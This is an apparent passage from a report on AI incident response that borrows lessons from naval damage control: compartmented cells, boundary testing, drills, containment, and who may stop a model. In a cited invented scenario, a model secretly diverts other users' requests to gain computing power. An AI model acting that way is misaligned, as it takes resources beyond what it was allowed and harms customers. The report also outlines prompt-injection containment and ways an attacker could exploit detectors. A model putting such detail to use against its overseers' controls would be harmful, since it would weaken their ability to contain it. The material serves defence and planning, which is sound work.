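Because these numbers are made up, the formula is mainly useful for comparing improvements. If the developer doubles the number of cells, so that each holds 25 workloads, the expected exposure falls from 145 to about 122. If it keeps the 20 cells and halves the chance of crossing to 5 per cent, the exposure falls to about 97. With a 10 per cent chance of crossing, the expected exposure stays at roughly 100 workloads or more, however small the cells become. Once the exposure is near that level, improving the shared services would help more than adding cells.

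The same average can also describe very different risks. If each crossing succeeds or fails independently, the intruder will usually reach a few extra cells and has almost no chance of reaching all 20. But if one package service connects every cell, there might be a 90 per cent chance that the intruder stays in one cell and a 10 per cent chance that it reaches all 20. The expected number of compromised cells is 2.9 in both cases. A developer that could survive losing five cells but not twenty should worry much more about the package service.

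The formula also leaves out progressive flooding, in which an intruder who reaches a second cell can try again from there. If each attempt from a newly reached cell has an independent 10 per cent chance, one further round raises the expected reach from 2.9 cells to about 5.7, or nearly 290 workloads, and more rounds would raise it again. The Norwegian investigators' method suits this problem well. It starts with what the intruder holds, adds everything reachable from there, and repeats until nothing new appears.

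A small expected reach doesn't guarantee a short recovery. The developer may need to rebuild only 145 workloads, but it also has to check the other 855 until it can show that they are clean.

### What division costs

Czop and colleagues warn that duplicating and separating everything on a ship carries a severe penalty in weight, space and cost. In their firefighting example, they protect the seawater main, which the hoses and pumps need anyway, and use it to back up the sprinklers' freshwater supply, so they don't have to protect a second water system. An AI developer could economise similarly by giving every cell its own way to withdraw credentials while leaving billing shared.

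Cells need more spare computing capacity than a single pool does, and idle chips are expensive. In a single pool, a lull in requests from some customers tends to offset a burst from others. If demand varies independently across the 20 cells, each cell needs a reserve about 4.5 times (the square root of 20) as large relative to its size to have the same chance of running short. A 2 per cent reserve for the single pool would become about 9 per cent in each cell.

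Division also slows down changes. A cautious developer would update one cell and watch it for, say, an hour before updating the next, so 20 cells would take 20 hours. That is a good way to catch a faulty update, but if the update is a new classifier that blocks a dangerous jailbreak, the last cell stays exposed for most of a day. The developer has to decide which kinds of fix should go to every cell at once, and accept that a mistake in one of those fixes will also reach every cell.

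The boundaries would probably irritate researchers most, because they want to compare checkpoints, reuse one another's data and start experiments without waiting for permission. If the boundaries make this too slow, researchers will find ways round them, much as the frigate crews stayed in Yankee when the rules called for Zulu. Graded conditions like the navy's would be a better way to plan for this inconvenience. Connections marked X, such as a direct route from a research laptop to the weights in public use, would stay closed unless someone logged a reason to open them. Those marked Y would close whenever a system served customers. Those marked Z, perhaps including package downloads and most administrators' logins, would close only during an alarm. Connections to the logs, the command to stop agents and the means of withdrawing credentials would be marked W and stay open even during an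 alarm, because responders depend on them.

The pump hoses on Helge Ingstad also have a close equivalent. Responders in a hurry may log in to every affected machine with one powerful account. An intruder still on one of those machines may be able to steal that account's credentials and use them on the others. A separate emergency account for each cell takes longer to set up, but it lets responders work in one cell without giving an intruder a way into the rest.

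### How to test that a boundary holds

The way to test a boundary is to attack it. After the frigate's loss, investigators used one of the navy's standard tests on a door at the stern, spraying it with a fire hose, and saw no leak. When they applied the pressure the door would face under water, it leaked. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority recommended a review of the test methods. Reading a developer's firewall rules is a bit like the hose test. It's worth doing, but it's a weak test of whether the boundary would withstand an attack.

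A closer equivalent of the pressure test would give an auditor full control of one cell, as if an intruder had already got in. The developer would put a harmless marker file in every other cell, and the auditor would try to read or change those files. With 20 cells, a program can try each cell's credentials in every other cell, 380 combinations in all. The shared services need separate tests. The auditor might put a harmless package in the common store and see which cells install it, or ask the identity system for a credential that belongs to another cell.

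Another useful test is to switch off a shared service when an outage would do little harm. Any cell that stops working depends on that service, even if the design documents show otherwise, as they can be wrong for years. Neither the frigate's builders nor the classification society that later inspected the design noticed that the hollow shafts joined separate compartments.

The auditor should also test the closed condition by trying to use a connection from the other side after engineers order it to close. The auditor shouldn't rely on the control screen, because the one on the frigate Helge Ingstad showed an open valve as closed. Norway had lost another frigate, Oslo, in 1994, partly because openings weren't fully closed, and the inquiry into that loss called for people to check by hand that bolts and cleats were fastened. The auditor should also compare the log of permitted exceptions with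 the connections that are actually open.

The tests are better at finding openings than at proving that there are none. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of crossing could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A chance of about that size raised the expected exposure from 50 workloads to 145. This bound also assumes that the attempts resemble what an intruder would try, and a capable intruder may know of a flaw that the auditor doesn't.

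When a test finds an opening, someone has to be responsible for closing it by a set date, and the auditor has to test it again. It also helps if the auditor doesn't answer to the people who run the system. In Norway, the agency responsible for the frigates' technical safety could itself accept departures from the rules, and known faults in the pumping system went unfixed for years.

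## Training responders and rehearsing the plan

Crews on Norway's frigates habitually failed to follow the written rule for closing up the ship after an alarm. In an emergency, people tend to do what they are used to doing, so the success of a recovery plan depends on what the responders have practised.

### Four levels of training

The US Navy's 1995 policy divides survivability training into four levels. Everyone who serves on a ship takes the first, and people with more responsibility also take the others.

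| Level | Who | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Everyone | Weapon effects, escape routes, protective equipment, fighting a real fire under supervision | In initial training, with further qualifications within six months of each posting to a ship |
| II | Specialists such as engineers, flight-deck crew and people who handle fuel or ammunition | Setting fire and flood boundaries, using and maintaining the equipment | Within six months of joining the ship |
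| III | Repair party leaders, in-port emergency teams, teams that help other ships | Working together, in drills based on the weapons they are likely to face | As senior commanders decide |
| IV | The captain, the second-in-command, heads of department, repair party leaders | Judging what still works, and deciding what to contain and which systems to restore first | As senior commanders decide |

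Level IV training covers setting priorities as a skill that needs practice. A captain may know that the ship must float before it can fight but still struggle to choose between two damaged switchboards with incomplete information. It also covers how to run drills. Repair party leaders train at both top levels, presumably because they must lead a team and understand what the captain wants from it.

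The U.S. Navy's *Surface Ship and Submarine Survivability Training Requirements* (2016) extended the policy to submarines and added a level 0, which only familiarizes recruits with firefighting. Recruits going straight to sea take level I after graduation, just before they leave for their first ship.

### USS Franklin and the firefighting schools

On 19 March 1945 the carrier USS Franklin was launching aircraft 50 nautical miles off Japan when a dive-bomber hit it with two bombs. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 043* (2020), no other American ship has survived such damage and casualties. CatalogIt's museum entry *The USS Franklin (CV-13) Battles Fires at Sea* puts the death toll at 807, though counts differ.

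The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, quoted in Semaphore, thought that saving Franklin had taken "something more than courage". He believed that Franklin and many of the ships hit by kamikazes would have been lost without the firefighting schools and better techniques that the Navy introduced in 1942–43.

Morison's judgement deserves some weight, but he credits the schools and the techniques together, and Franklin's crew also had experience of fighting fires aboard the ship. The U.S. Navy Bureau of Ships' *War Damage Report No. 56* (1946) covers four attacks that damaged the ship in just over five months. In one of them, on 30 October 1944, 56 men died and the crew put out severe fires, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-042-1*. Some of the men who saved Franklin in March may have learned as much from that fire as from any school.

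### The loss of USS Bonhomme Richard

The assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard burned in much easier circumstances. On Sunday 12 July 2020 it was at a pier in San Diego, 19 months into an overhaul, with a fire department on the base and other warships nearby. The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021) attributed the fire to arson, but blamed the loss of the ship on the failure to put it out.

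Their account, with some of the early times from The Maritime Executive's *Failed Firefighting Response Led to Loss of $1.2B Amphib* (2021), gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:00 | A fire starts in a vehicle hold low in the ship |
| About 8:10 | A sailor sees a white haze, smells no smoke and doesn't report it |
| About 8:15 | A contractor's report of smoke reaches the engineering duty officer |
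| 8:20 | The crew hear the first announcement |
| About 8:24 | The crew begin to organise a response |
| Just after 8:30 | The base's firefighters arrive and get no clear direction |
| About 9:00 | A hose team gets partway into the hold, sprays only to cool the space, and withdraws when one member runs low on air |
| By 9:30 | The crew are leaving the ship |
| By 9:44 | Someone cuts the shore power, which disables the ship's water and foam systems |
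| 10:50 | A large explosion follows, less than five minutes after the last firefighter gets out |

The fire burned for more than four days, and the Navy scrapped the ship.

Some of the early delay occurred because the officer on watch wanted to be sure and sent people to investigate the smoke before raising the alarm. The duty crew also lacked radios and relied on their own mobile phones, and the ship's loudspeakers didn't work in many areas. The officer in charge of the ship that morning was doing the job for the first time.

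Only 29 of the 216 fire stations were working. Nobody used the ship's foam sprinkler system, although the crew had brought part of it back into service three months earlier. None of the crew members investigators interviewed had thought of using it or knew where its button was. Rescue teams from neighbouring ships came to help, but the crew never gave them anything to do. The captain and four other senior leaders reached the pier before the explosion but did not take charge, and many people there believed the base's firefighters already had.

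The U.S. Navy's records show that 89 per cent of the crew had completed the general firefighting course, and more people than required had completed the advanced ones. The crew's drill record was much worse. Each of the ship's eight emergency teams needed a fire drill every 60 days, so the ship needed at least 48 a year. The teams logged 37 in the year before the fire and failed 16 of them. Eleven of those failures came in a row, between December 2019 and February 2020, and the captain told the investigators he hadn't known. The tracking system listed only three duty sections, so it would have required too few drills.

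The drills were also too easy. All of them simulated an ordinary fire in one of three sleeping areas. Several sailors said they walked through each drill beforehand in the exact place where it would be held, and that they hadn't put on breathing sets in more than a year. Nobody had practised with foam for over a year either.

The scores were also a poor measure of how quickly the crew responded. In July 2019 outside evaluators gave the crew 95.83 per cent for a drill in which the fire party took 16 minutes to engage the fire, or 23 according to the evaluators' own timeline. The limit in the ship's regular drills was 12 minutes. Officials postponed the next outside drill twice, partly because earlier scores had been good, and after the pandemic began it never took place.

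The investigators' figures don't entirely agree. According to their summary, the crew missed the time standard on 14 consecutive occasions before the fire, but their detailed findings include three drills in June 2020 that earned full marks for fighting the simulated fire within 12 minutes. The investigators may have used different standards for the two counts, or the crew may have graded its own drills generously.

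The emergency team that day had 19 members, six of whom did not know their assigned jobs. The team leader didn't reach the ship until after nine that morning because his car wouldn't start. He had never led a full firefighting drill.

### How far this evidence goes

We can't tell from either fire how many ships training saves. People remember Franklin because it survived, and there is no equally damaged carrier with an untrained crew to compare it with. So much went wrong at once on Bonhomme Richard that a well-drilled crew might also have lost the ship. That fire is better evidence of how a lack of training causes particular failures, since even in a large and brave crew, a sailor who has never heard of the foam button won't press it.

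The U.S. Navy's Major Fires Review, which covered 15 fires between 2008 and 2020, suggests that the Bonhomme Richard fire was not an isolated case. According to GAO's *Navy Ship Fires* (2023), the reviewers found that crews were adequately trained for fires at sea but unprepared for fires in port, and that there were too few realistic drills with fire departments on shore.

But all 15 of those fires were serious, and the best evidence for training would be fires that a trained crew put out quickly. GAO found that the Navy's data on fires that did less than $2.5 million of damage were incomplete. The auditors also found that the Navy had never assessed whether its fire training as a whole made fires rarer or less severe. They list five things an organisation can measure: whether trainees liked the course, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, whether results improve,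 and whether the benefit exceeds the cost. Course completion, which looked good on Bonhomme Richard, doesn't measure any of these.

An AI developer could get better evidence than the Navy has on whether training works, because minor incidents such as a leaked credential or a failed update are much more common than ship fires. It could train a randomly chosen half of its on-call teams first and compare how quickly the two halves deal with real incidents over the next six months.

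### A programme for an AI developer

A developer could adapt the Navy's levels like this. The intervals are suggestions.

| Who | What they practise | How often | What the drill times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access to internal systems | Reporting something odd without first having to prove it | On joining, then yearly | First sign to report |
| Engineers who can change models, classifiers or credentials | Stopping an agent, withdrawing a credential, closing a connection between cells | Before they get that access, then quarterly | Order to confirmed stop |
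| On-call response teams | A whole incident they haven't seen before, sometimes at night | Every 60 days for each team | Alarm to containment, and containment to restored service |
| Executives and their deputies | Deciding what to switch off, what to restore first and what to tell customers | Twice a year | Facts reaching them to decision |

The first row matters because the person who notices a problem may not work in security. On Bonhomme Richard, a sailor noticed haze and a contractor noticed smoke. The last row includes deputies because an incident may begin while the chief executive is on a plane.

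Under a U.S. Navy training manual, crews start with the basic actions of each job and move on to more complex and realistic scenarios. A new on-call engineer might similarly revoke a test credential with the instructions open, then under a time limit, and then while the usual login service is down.

The drills would take a modest amount of staff time. A developer with six on-call teams, each drilling six times a year, would run 36 drills. If each takes five people three hours, that comes to 540 hours, or roughly a third of one employee's year, plus the time needed to design the drills. Six drills a year is a small sample for judging one team, though. A team that passes all six could still have a true failure rate of almost 40 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, so the developer will learn more from whatever slowed the team down than from the pass rate.

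Bonhomme Richard's drills suggest some rules for running AI incident drills. Someone outside the team should time each drill, and the developer should record the time separately from any overall score. Responders should type the real commands, on isolated systems if necessary, instead of describing what they would do. The organiser should sometimes remove the team leader without warning. The developer should report failed drills to an executive who can pay for the repair, and should treat every on-call shift as a separate team.

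### Talking, breaking and restoring

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident while an organiser gives them updates. For example, a customer reports at two on a Saturday morning that an agent has been copying files it shouldn't have. Twenty minutes later the organiser adds that the intruder is reading the company's internal chat, so the group has to find another way to talk. Such exercises are cheap and suit executives, whose main job in an incident is to make decisions. They can expose a missing phone number or two people who each think the other is in charge, but they don't test whether the stop command works. A developer that held only tabletop exercises would be repeating the walk-through drills on Bonhomme Richard.

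Fault injection tests the machines as well, because engineers deliberately break part of a live system and watch what happens. *The Netflix Simian Army* (2011) describes a well-known example, a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off Netflix's servers at random. Netflix ran it during working hours, when engineers were there to fix whatever broke.

An AI developer could cut off a log server, let a credential expire early, or load an outdated but harmless checkpoint onto one server, then time how long its monitoring takes to detect the fault. It should start in one cell, stop the test if customer errors reach a set limit, and have someone ready to undo the fault. Responders might dismiss a real attack as another exercise. The developer can reduce this risk by giving one person on each shift a sealed list of the tests under way.

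Random faults are also easier to handle than human attackers, who can hide, read the responders' messages, and come back through another account. Some exercises therefore need a team that plays the attacker and reacts to what the responders do.

**Practice restorations** show whether the developer could rebuild its service. Engineers start the service on separate machines from saved copies of the weights, software and settings, and time the whole job, including the checks on the restored version. They should do this without the normal login service or package store, since an intruder may have made both unusable.

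A small test restoration can give a misleading estimate of how long a full one will take. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a single server can load them at 10 gigabytes a second. A test on that server takes 100 seconds. But if 1,000 servers must all load the weights from a store that can send out only 100 gigabytes a second, the job takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Engineers can shorten this by having servers copy the weights from one another, but they are unlikely to discover that they need to if they only restore one machine.

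### What can run without a person

People are slow to respond and expensive to keep on call at night, so developers, like navies, have good reason to automate. The U.S. Navy's *Shipboard Damage Control and Fire Protection Initiatives* (2012) aims to reduce the work of damage control as crews shrink, and calls for fire-resistant design so that less depends on people. For ships without crews, Bartlet and Savage conclude that designers must automate every crew task the ship still needs.

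Some emergency tasks can be eliminated in advance. One uncrewed ship design doesn't need powered watertight doors, because someone can close off its compartments before it leaves port. Similarly, an AI developer's responders don't need to close a connection during an incident if it can stay closed permanently.

The table takes some of Bartlet and Savage's crew tasks and adds a rough equivalent for an AI deployment.

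| Crew's task | AI equivalent | Can it run without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming an alarm | Comparing a warning with other logs | Mostly, if the logs are out of the intruder's reach |
| Closing doors and valves | Pausing one agent, withdrawing its credentials, blocking a large transfer from a server that holds weights | Yes, because a person can quickly reverse it |
| Operating fixed firefighting systems | Switching off a whole model | Only on strong evidence, agreed beforehand |
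| Reconfiguring power and machinery | Moving requests to other servers | Yes after a breakdown; after a break-in, only to servers that someone has checked |
| Assessing damage | Working out what an intruder changed | Software can search, but a person should judge the result |
| Setting priorities | Choosing which customers get service first | No, though software can apply a list that people have already agreed |

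The main limit on automatic responses is the disruption caused by false alarms. If a detector raises one false alarm a week and each alarm pauses one agent for ten minutes, the developer loses less than nine hours of one agent's work a year. If each alarm instead switches off a model that takes two hours to bring back, every customer loses 104 hours of service a year, or more than 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who learned what sets off the detector could also use it to shut the service down.

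Immediate shutdown may still be the right response to a few signs, such as weights leaving the network in bulk, since nobody can undo that loss. The alternative is to give a person a short time to object, say two minutes, and go ahead with the shutdown if nobody replies.

Bartlet and Savage want remote commanders to see the ship's condition in real time so that they can veto the control system's actions, which requires more than one communication path. They also want the ship to detect people on board and warn them before it does anything that could hurt them. A similar hazard is quite likely in AI incidents, though less physically dangerous. An automatic system could misclassify a responder's unusual commands as an attack and lock the responder out halfway through a repair, so drills should run with the automation switched on.

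AI models can do some of the responders' work, such as reading millions of log entries. A developer shouldn't use the model that may be compromised for this, or any model that runs on the affected servers. The substitute must also be capable of the work and not refuse it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had difficulty finding a usable model during an incident in 2026. Responders can test a substitute in a drill by giving it real attack logs from an earlier case.

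Responders still need training when systems are automated. The foam system on Bonhomme Richard could have done the work of many hose teams, but it needed maintenance, electricity and someone who knew it was there.

### Who sees the results

Governments and developers have begun to hold exercises for AI incidents, but they have published little about how quickly participants respond. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises with companies and other agencies in 2024 and drew on them for its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025). The playbook mainly covers how organisations should share information on AI security incidents, and it doesn't report how long participants took to contain an incident. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to run exercises for scenarios including a severe jailbreak and a security incident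 involving model weights, but set no time limits for them.

Outside auditors might fill some of this gap. Reuters reported this month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Whether the auditors can inspect drills will depend on the terms of their work and on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027.

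If the terms allow it, an auditor should ask for the raw times and the records of failed drills, and should run at least one drill at a time the team doesn't know in advance. The Navy began random, unannounced fire-safety inspections of its ships after the Bonhomme Richard fire. If an AI company objects that a published list of failed drills would help attackers, the auditor could keep the details confidential and publish only how many drills each company ran, how many met the time limit, and the slowest time.

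## Raising the alarm, deciding who may act, and containing the damage

A drill measures how quickly responders contain an incident after the alarm is raised. In a real incident, they can lose just as much time before that, working out whether anything is wrong and finding someone with the authority to act. On Bonhomme Richard, the first announcement to the crew came about 20 minutes after the fire started.

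Containment only has to stop an incident from spreading or doing further harm, so responders can contain a break-in before they know who is behind it or how the intruder got in.

### The first hours, in order

Suppose that at two in the morning a monitoring program at an AI company reports that one engineer's credential is downloading customers' conversations. The responders have six things to do:

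1. Confirm the signal. The on-call engineer compares the report with a second source, such as the login records, and phones the credential's owner. The rest of the team should get the alarm at the same time, not after the check.
2. Estimate the extent. The responders list everything the credential can open. The logs alone are a poor guide, because they show only what the intruder has done so far, and the intruder may have edited them.
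3. Set a boundary. The responders close the connections between those systems and the rest of the deployment.
4. Stop the spread. Inside the boundary, they withdraw the credential, end the sessions it opened and halt any agents that were using it.
5. Preserve evidence. They copy the logs, the servers' working memory and the model versions in use before anyone restarts or deletes anything.
6. Notify. They tell the affected customers, other companies that may have the same problem, and the authorities.

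The steps overlap, and the fifth step's place in the order is debatable. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain anything. It also advises them to keep the model's raw answers, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next day, so investigators can't recreate what it did by asking again.

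Copying first makes sense when the harm is slow. But copying a large system can take many minutes, and the intruder can keep acting during that time. In a fast incident, it is probably better to cut the affected servers off from the network, leave them switched on so that their memory survives, and then copy them.

There is also a case for waiting longer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections* that defenders sometimes let an attacker continue, unaware that it has been detected, to learn who it is and how to keep it out. That is reasonable if the attacker can reach only test data, but hard to justify while it is stealing customers' conversations.

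### How a ship's crew divides the work

On an American warship, an officer called the damage control assistant runs the response from a room called damage control central. People there compare reports from around the ship and mark the damage on diagrams to estimate how stable the ship still is. Repair parties do the physical work, each in its own area. According to the U.S. Navy manual, every ship has at least three: one forward, one aft and one for the propulsion machinery.

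When someone reports a fire on a naval ship, at least four trained firefighters and the fire marshal go straight to it, without stopping to put on protective clothing or breathing sets. If they don't have it under control within a preset time, a full team relieves them. An AI company could set a similar limit for its on-call engineer, with the full team joining after perhaps 15 minutes even if the engineer hasn't asked for help.

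A hit may destroy damage control central, so the Navy decides beforehand the order in which repair stations will take over. *Repair Parties And Teams*, a Navy training text, lists three factors for setting that order: each station's location, its officer's seniority, and its communications. If every circuit fails, messengers carry the reports by hand. An AI company needs a second team that already has the authority to take over and whose accounts don't depend on the first team's login system.

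*Principles of Controlling Flooding*, a US Navy lesson hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the order of work after a ship starts to flood. The crew first sets flooding boundaries, which are the watertight walls, decks and doors where they intend to stop the water. Next they decide which spaces to pump out first, using a diagram that shows how flooding in each space affects the ship. They then judge whether the ship is in immediate danger of sinking or capsizing before trying to bring it upright. Fire boundaries follow the same principle, and some crew members close and watch the spaces around a fire while others fight it.

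### Why the hole comes before the pumps

The speed of flooding explains why the crew set boundaries before they start pumping. For an ideal hole, with nothing to slow the water down, the flow in US gallons is:

**gallons per minute = 3,600 × hole area in square feet × √(depth in feet)**

Water enters at the speed of an object that has fallen from the surface to the hole, which is about 8 × √depth in feet per second. Multiplying the 8 by 60 seconds per minute and 7.48 gallons per cubic foot gives the 3,600. A one-square-foot hole nine feet down admits 3,600 × 1 × 3, or 10,800 gallons a minute, which is about 42 tonnes of seawater.

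The Navy's P-100 portable pump can remove only a small fraction of this. The manufacturer's data sheet, Darley's *P-100 2BE10YDN* (2025), rates it at 250 gallons a minute at low pressure. The US environmental regulator's *Portable Damage Control Drain Pump Wet Exhaust* (EPA, 2018) gives a lower rating of 100 gallons a minute, at much higher pressure. Even at Darley's figure, the crew would need 44 pumps to keep up. A real hole with sharp edges lets in about 60 per cent of the ideal flow, which would still take 26 pumps.

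Even a bad plug helps more than another pump. A sharp-edged hole of 21 square inches at the same depth lets in about 945 gallons a minute, enough to need four pumps. If someone hammers in a piece of wood that fills 15 of those square inches, the flow falls to about 270 gallons a minute, slightly more than one pump can handle.

The crew also have little time. A compartment 40 feet square and 10 feet high holds about 120,000 gallons, so the one-square-foot hole would fill it in roughly 20 minutes. If the doors are still open by then, the water spreads to the next compartment.

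Computer incidents don't follow one formula, but some are just as fast. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million to a software fault in under an hour in 2012. An intruder copying a one-terabyte model at a gigabyte a second would finish in 17 minutes. If the network limited that connection to 10 megabytes a second, the copy would take about 28 hours, and a responder who acted an hour late could still stop most of it.

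Responders can also make the mistake of restoring systems before cutting off the intruder's access, which is like pumping out a flooded ship before plugging the hole. If they rebuild ten servers an hour while the intruder uses a stolen credential to get into twelve more, they fall two servers further behind every hour.

### Restricting a model without switching it off

Switching a model off is the surest way to stop it from doing harm through the developer's service, but this also cuts off every legitimate user. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe a range of milder measures, which they call deployment corrections. All of them require the developer to control access to the model, so they don't work on published or stolen weights.

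| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves running | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By user | Known attackers, or everyone who isn't on an approved list | The whole model for everyone else | Innocent people in a blocked group |
| By frequency of use | Harm that needs many requests | The same abilities, more slowly | Heavy users, especially those who run agents |
| By capability | One kind of output or skill | Most other work | People with a good reason to use that skill |
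| By use case | Harm through one kind of application or tool | Other applications | Businesses that depend on the restricted one |
| Full shutdown | All use through the developer's service | Nothing except copies held elsewhere | Everyone, and most of all customers without a substitute |

The developer can restrict access by user in two ways. It can block particular accounts or internet addresses, which is quick, though the attacker may open another account. Or it can admit only people on an approved list, which is much stricter and useful when nobody knows who the attackers are. But attackers could still get in by breaking into an approved account. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a company considers keeping its approved customers connected during an attack and decides against it for this reason.

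Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, users, applications or calls to other software. In another invented case, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run continuously, and some people use them for political sabotage and to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. Frequency limits do little to prevent harm that requires only one answer, such as a design for a dangerous virus.

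To restrict a capability, the developer can filter the model's output, reduce how much text it can take in at once, stop customers from training it further, or limit how far it can act without instructions. The classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 was one such correction. Filters are fairly quick to add, while training the model to avoid a subject takes longer. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that the usual training method steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability. Some of these measures also break customers' software. For example, a program that sends long documents will fail if the developer shortens the permitted input.

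A developer can restrict a model's use cases by banning high-stakes applications, replacing the general model with narrower versions, or removing tools such as web browsing. To enforce a ban, the developer has to know what customers do with the model, which requires checking who they are. Removing a tool is easier to enforce because the developer's own servers can refuse calls to it.

Full shutdown ranges from withdrawing the model from sale to cutting the power or destroying the weights. The developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions that could have the same fault. Destroying anything in the first hours would usually be a mistake, because investigators may need it.

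Shutdown gets harder as more people depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built on either. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could now lead to deaths. They want developers and customers to agree beforehand on substitutes, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. They also suggest that contracts waive uptime guarantees in emergencies, so that developers aren't under pressure to turn a dangerous model back on.

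CoSAI has since matched containment to the way a system is built. For a plain chatbot, it suggests stricter checks on inputs and outputs. If the system remembers past conversations, responders should isolate the session and reset the memory, where a malicious instruction could survive. If it retrieves documents from a collection, they should quarantine the suspect ones. If it is an agent, they should disable its tools and tighten its permissions. CoSAI also lists purging the conversation history, which would destroy evidence unless responders copied the history first.

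One of CoSAI's sample plans deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. If the instructions came from a user, responders suspend that user's session. If they came from a web page, responders filter or remove the page. If they were in the agent's own configuration, responders take the agent offline. Responses like these affect fewer customers than most of the restrictions in the table, but responders can't choose one until they know where the instructions came from.

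### Withdrawing credentials and halting agents

O'Brien and colleagues' list concentrates on access to the model, so it omits credentials for the systems around it, but CoSAI includes revoking leaked keys. Revocation stops an intruder or an agent from using those keys to enter other systems, while the model can continue to answer requests. It also cuts off any legitimate program that used the same key, which is another reason to give each program its own.

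Changing a password doesn't always lock an intruder out. At login, many systems give the user a token, a temporary pass that other servers accept until it expires. If tokens last an hour and the servers don't check for cancelled ones, an intruder could keep up to an hour of access after losing the password. Responders need to cancel the tokens, end the open sessions and try the old credential to make sure it fails. They should also look for accounts or keys that the intruder created. If the intruder controls the central identity system, responders have to regain control of that first.

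Halting an agent abruptly can leave its work half done. For example, an agent that is transferring money may have taken it from one account without yet adding it to the other. An orderly halt lets the agent finish or undo its current step before it stops, which suits an agent that has only made a mistake. A hostile agent could use the extra time to do more damage, so responders also need a command that stops an agent at once, even if that leaves work unfinished.

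Disabling the agent's tools is often a good compromise. The model can keep producing text, which lets responders see what it was trying to do, but its commands no longer take effect. Responders still have to find whatever the agent has started elsewhere, including other agents, scheduled jobs and queued messages, because these may continue after the first agent is stopped.

### Who may stop a model

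On a ship, the authority needed depends on the action. When the general alarm sounds, the crew go to their stations and set condition Zebra without asking permission. Only the captain can decide to abandon ship. According to the lesson hosted by FAS, the damage control officer should report that the ship is in danger of sinking or capsizing, and why, but should not recommend abandoning it.

An AI company could divide authority in a similar way:

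| Who decides | Likely speed | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Seconds | It responds only to signs that its designers foresaw | Blocking one output, pausing one agent, stopping a bulk transfer of weights |
| On-call engineer | Minutes | The engineer may hesitate over the cost | Any temporary restriction, including an emergency shutdown |
| Executive | Half an hour or more at night | The executive may be out of reach or under commercial pressure | Long shutdowns, and choices between groups of customers |

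In CoSAI's example of a division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, AI engineers carry it out, the legal team gives advice, and the communications team is informed. These roles are clear, but the process could be slow, because the model stays on if the engineers have to wait overnight for legal advice. Lawyers can give most of their advice earlier, when the company writes the plan.

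O'Brien and colleagues describe a night-time emergency in which a model secretly diverts other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 per cent of its answers are irrelevant to the question, and over the next hour this rises to 30 per cent. The share of answers that customers mark as unsatisfactory passes the company's limit of 3 per cent, and the system automatically cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By five the security team has found that something has tampered with the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down.

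The example also shows that the wording of a trigger affects how soon it fires. Only about one in ten of the wrong answers goes to a person who could mark it. If the limit applied to all answers, 15 per cent wrong answers would produce at most 1.5 per cent marked ones, and the trigger wouldn't fire until the fault had doubled, up to an hour later. If the limit applied only to answers that people had read, the trigger would probably fire in the first few minutes. Because essential customers were exempt, they kept getting wrong answers until the final shutdown, though their reports helped the team find the cause.

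Some companies let many employees stop work. O'Brien and colleagues mention that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to pause it, and that Amazon lets customer-service staff withdraw a product after complaints. An AI company could let any on-call engineer stop a model but require more people to agree before it restarts. For this to work, the company has to treat honest false alarms as part of the job, because an engineer who expects to be blamed for a million dollars of lost sales will phone an executive before stopping the model.

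People outside the company may also be able to shut the model down. A cloud provider that hosts the model can cut off its servers, and a government can order a suspension, as the US did with Fable 5. The plan should name a contact at each so that the first conversation happens before an emergency.

### Weighing a false alarm against delay

Suppose that an alarm has a probability p of being real. Each hour of waiting does harm h if it is real, and each hour of unnecessary stoppage costs c if it isn't. Stopping while the team investigates is the better choice when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, which simplifies to:

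**stop first if p > c ÷ (c + h)**

The length of the investigation doesn't matter, because it multiplies the harm from intrusion and the harm from stoppage equally. If an hour of intrusion does nine times as much harm as an hour of stoppage, the team should stop first whenever the alarm has more than a 10 per cent chance of being real, rather than wait until it is probably real.

Alarms in a large system may be right far less often than that. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, one of them is hostile, and its detector always catches the hostile one but wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. It gets about 100 false alarms for each real one, so p is about 1 per cent. Shutting down the whole model each time would mean about 100 shutdowns a day. Pausing only the flagged session is far less disruptive, and the formula supports it if an hour of the hostile session would do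 more than about 100 times the harm of an hour's pause. A hostile agent with access to customers' data could easily do that much harm.

O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using the formula. They recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for severe responses, such as shutdown. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms begin to assume that every alarm is false. The team would then respond more slowly to real alarms, and the formula doesn't account for that delay.

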